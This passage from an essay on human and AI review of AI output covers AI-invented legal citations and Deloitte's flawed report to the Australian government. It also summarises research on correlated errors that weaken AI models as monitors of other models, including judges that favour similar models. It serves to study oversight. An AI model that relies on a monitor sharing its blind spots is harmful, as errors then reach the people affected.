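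The most senior lawyer on the team, a partner at Ellis George, used AI tools to prepare an outline. He emailed it to the other firm, K&L Gates, without mentioning the AI. Relying partly on the outline, an associate at K&L Gates drafted the brief with help from an associate at Ellis George, and partners at both firms commented on the draft. Ellis George then finalised and filed it. Three of these four lawyers gave sworn statements about their part in it:

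| Lawyer | What he checked before filing | What he says he assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Senior partner, Ellis George | Commented on the draft and approved the revisions | The people drafting the brief would check its citations |
| Associate, K&L Gates | The cases he had found himself | Someone had already checked the cases in the outline |
| Partner, K&L Gates | Read a draft and gave high-level comments | Finalising the brief would include a citation check |

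So at least four lawyers worked on the brief, and it seems none of them checked the AI's citations. After the special master (a retired judge handling part of the case) demanded a full check, each of the three lawyers in the table listed the same ten problems within three days, some as small as a wrong page number. The senior partner said he had compared his findings with his colleagues', so the lists aren't independent, but they show the errors were easy to find once someone looked.

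Nobody overruled a correct objection either, because nobody raised one. According to their statements, each lawyer thought somebody else had checked the citations or would check them. They wrote those statements while facing sanctions, although the special master saw no reason to doubt them. The statements don't show whether any of the three would have checked the citations if he had worked alone.

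The special master discovered the problem because the cited cases interested him and he tried to read them. He emailed the firms about two citations he couldn't verify. Later that day they sent a new version that fixed those two but still contained about six of the AI's errors. The K&L Gates partner said he had been confident the problem was limited to what the special master had noticed.

The special master called the resubmission perhaps the worst part of the affair. He refused to consider the brief and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. If the insurer's team leader finds an invented clause in one of the AI's letters, she should likewise check the rest of the letter, not just correct that clause.

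### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

The second case involves more reviewers, but less is publicly known about what each of them did. In July 2025 Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) on the system that applies penalties to jobseekers. In a letter that September, Deloitte (2025) said its team had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. Deloitte reviewed the AI's output before using it but corrected only some of the errors. Deloitte didn't say in the letter how many people took part in the review or whether they looked up the sources.

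The department had also looked at the footnotes. Emails released by DEWR (2025) show that an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems three days before the date of the final report, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. The final report cites a nonexistent book in six footnotes, but none of the problems listed was about whether a source was real. The emails don't show that anyone had asked the official to check this.

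In August a welfare academic noticed the false references and told a journalist, who contacted the department and Deloitte. The same day, Deloitte told the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist pointed out that the report also attributed words to a judge that didn't appear in the court order it cited, so the first correction was incomplete, as in the legal case.

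The department then checked each citation but missed an inconsistency. Its table marks footnotes 137 and 140 as accurate, although they cite the same 2017 work on Dutch welfare, one as part of a book and the other as part of a journal. The checker may have stopped after finding a real work with the right title.

Deloitte's Chief Risk Officer directed another review, and the firm delivered a corrected report in September. The version of DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) now on the department's website contains further corrections from February 2026.

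Deloitte and the department disagree about what the firm disclosed. Deloitte wrote in its September letter that the department knew the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw (2025), a deputy secretary at the department, replied that Deloitte had never told the department that AI was the cause. She also wrote that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI, and she asked the firm to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.

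In October, Deloitte's chief executive apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Together with the September letter, this suggests that some review took place, but less than the firm required. The letters don't identify which step people skipped, or why.

### Can another AI do the first review?

Having a second AI review the output before people check it would reduce the number of errors that reach them, as long as the two AIs make different mistakes. Several studies suggest that they often make the same ones.

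In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also found that a model judging other models' answers favoured models similar to itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Even models from different companies may not make mistakes independently. In an extreme case, two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

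Voting among many models doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Weaker models may have outvoted the best one, but if their errors had been independent, the majority would probably have been right almost every time.

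People's errors seem to overlap less than AI models' errors, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but those figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster look wrong at once.

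The danger for the insurer is that a weak AI reviewer will make people less careful without removing many errors. Suppose the AI's letters contain 50 errors, and the claims handler misses 20% of them, or 10. If an AI reviewer has most of the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the letters and catches only 10 errors, 40 reach the handler. If he then misses 25% instead of 20%, 10 errors still get through. If the AI reviewer catches 40, only 10 reach him, so even if he missed them all, no more errors would get through than before.

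An insurer should therefore test the AI reviewer on errors that the AI writer makes, and hide its approval from the handler until he has made his own decision. Starting the AI reviewer in a new session may also help. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that a model's second review of its own work caught planted errors better in a new session than in the session that had produced the work. However, the experiment used only one model, and the new session showed no reliable advantage over a single review.

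AI reviewers may also lack knowledge that the organisation's staff take for granted. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five short programs. One program divided an insurance premium by 365 days when it should have used the actual number of days, and a reviewer can spot that error only by knowing the insurance rule. Across the experiments, AI reviewers caught from none to all of the bugs, depending on the model and how much specialist knowledge the bugs required. With so few bugs the percentages mean little, but an experienced claims handler would be a useful second reader for this type of error.

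A mechanical check is different from a human or AI opinion. If a programmer writes the premium rule as a test, the computer runs the program and compares its answer with the correct one, regardless of who wrote the code or how convincing the explanation is. Computer-checked proofs in mathematics work similarly. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the previous ones. It applies the same fixed rules to every step, no matter how many correct steps came before.

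People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless. But reading the statement takes far less work than reading the proof. Most prose can't be checked this way, but parts of it can. A program could confirm that each clause cited in the insurer's letter exists in the claimant's policy, or that each case cited in a legal brief exists and contains the quoted words. This check would have caught the invented cases and quotations in the *Lacey* brief, leaving the lawyers to judge whether the real cases supported their argument.

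### Two rules that spell out human review

The European Union's AI Act contains a rare legal requirement for double reading of AI output. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces on a security camera to a database. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

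Because both people must confirm a match, either one can stop a false match, which is sensible when a mistake could lead to an innocent person's arrest. The rule doesn't help find people whom the software fails to identify. It also doesn't explicitly require hiding the first person's answer from the second, and both know that the software has proposed a match.

False matches are also likely to involve people who look alike, so both checkers may find the same ones difficult. If each checker accepts 20 of 100 false matches, both will accept 4 when their errors are independent, but 12 under the nuclear handbook's "high" dependence. Organisations could reduce this overlap by hiding the first checker's answer from the second and mixing in some known false matches. The Act also lets EU or national law waive the two-person requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would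 be disproportionate, which could exempt many of the most serious uses.

A pilot in Utah reduces human review over time. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments from a short list of creams and other skin products. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

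This gives the physician a chance to find common problems before the AI works with less supervision, and the short list of treatments limits the harm. But 100 cases are too few to learn much about rare errors. Even if the physician finds no mistakes in the first 100, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 cases without a mistake, it could still be about 0.6%.

These limits assume that the physician notices every error. If she sees the AI's choice before making her own, she may approve some wrong prescriptions, which would make the AI look safer than it is. The pilot could test for this by having her choose a treatment for some patients before she sees the AI's suggestion. In the later stages, the review happens after the fact, so it can't stop a patient from starting the wrong treatment. But it can take account of how the patient responded, which the physician couldn't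 know when approving the first 100.
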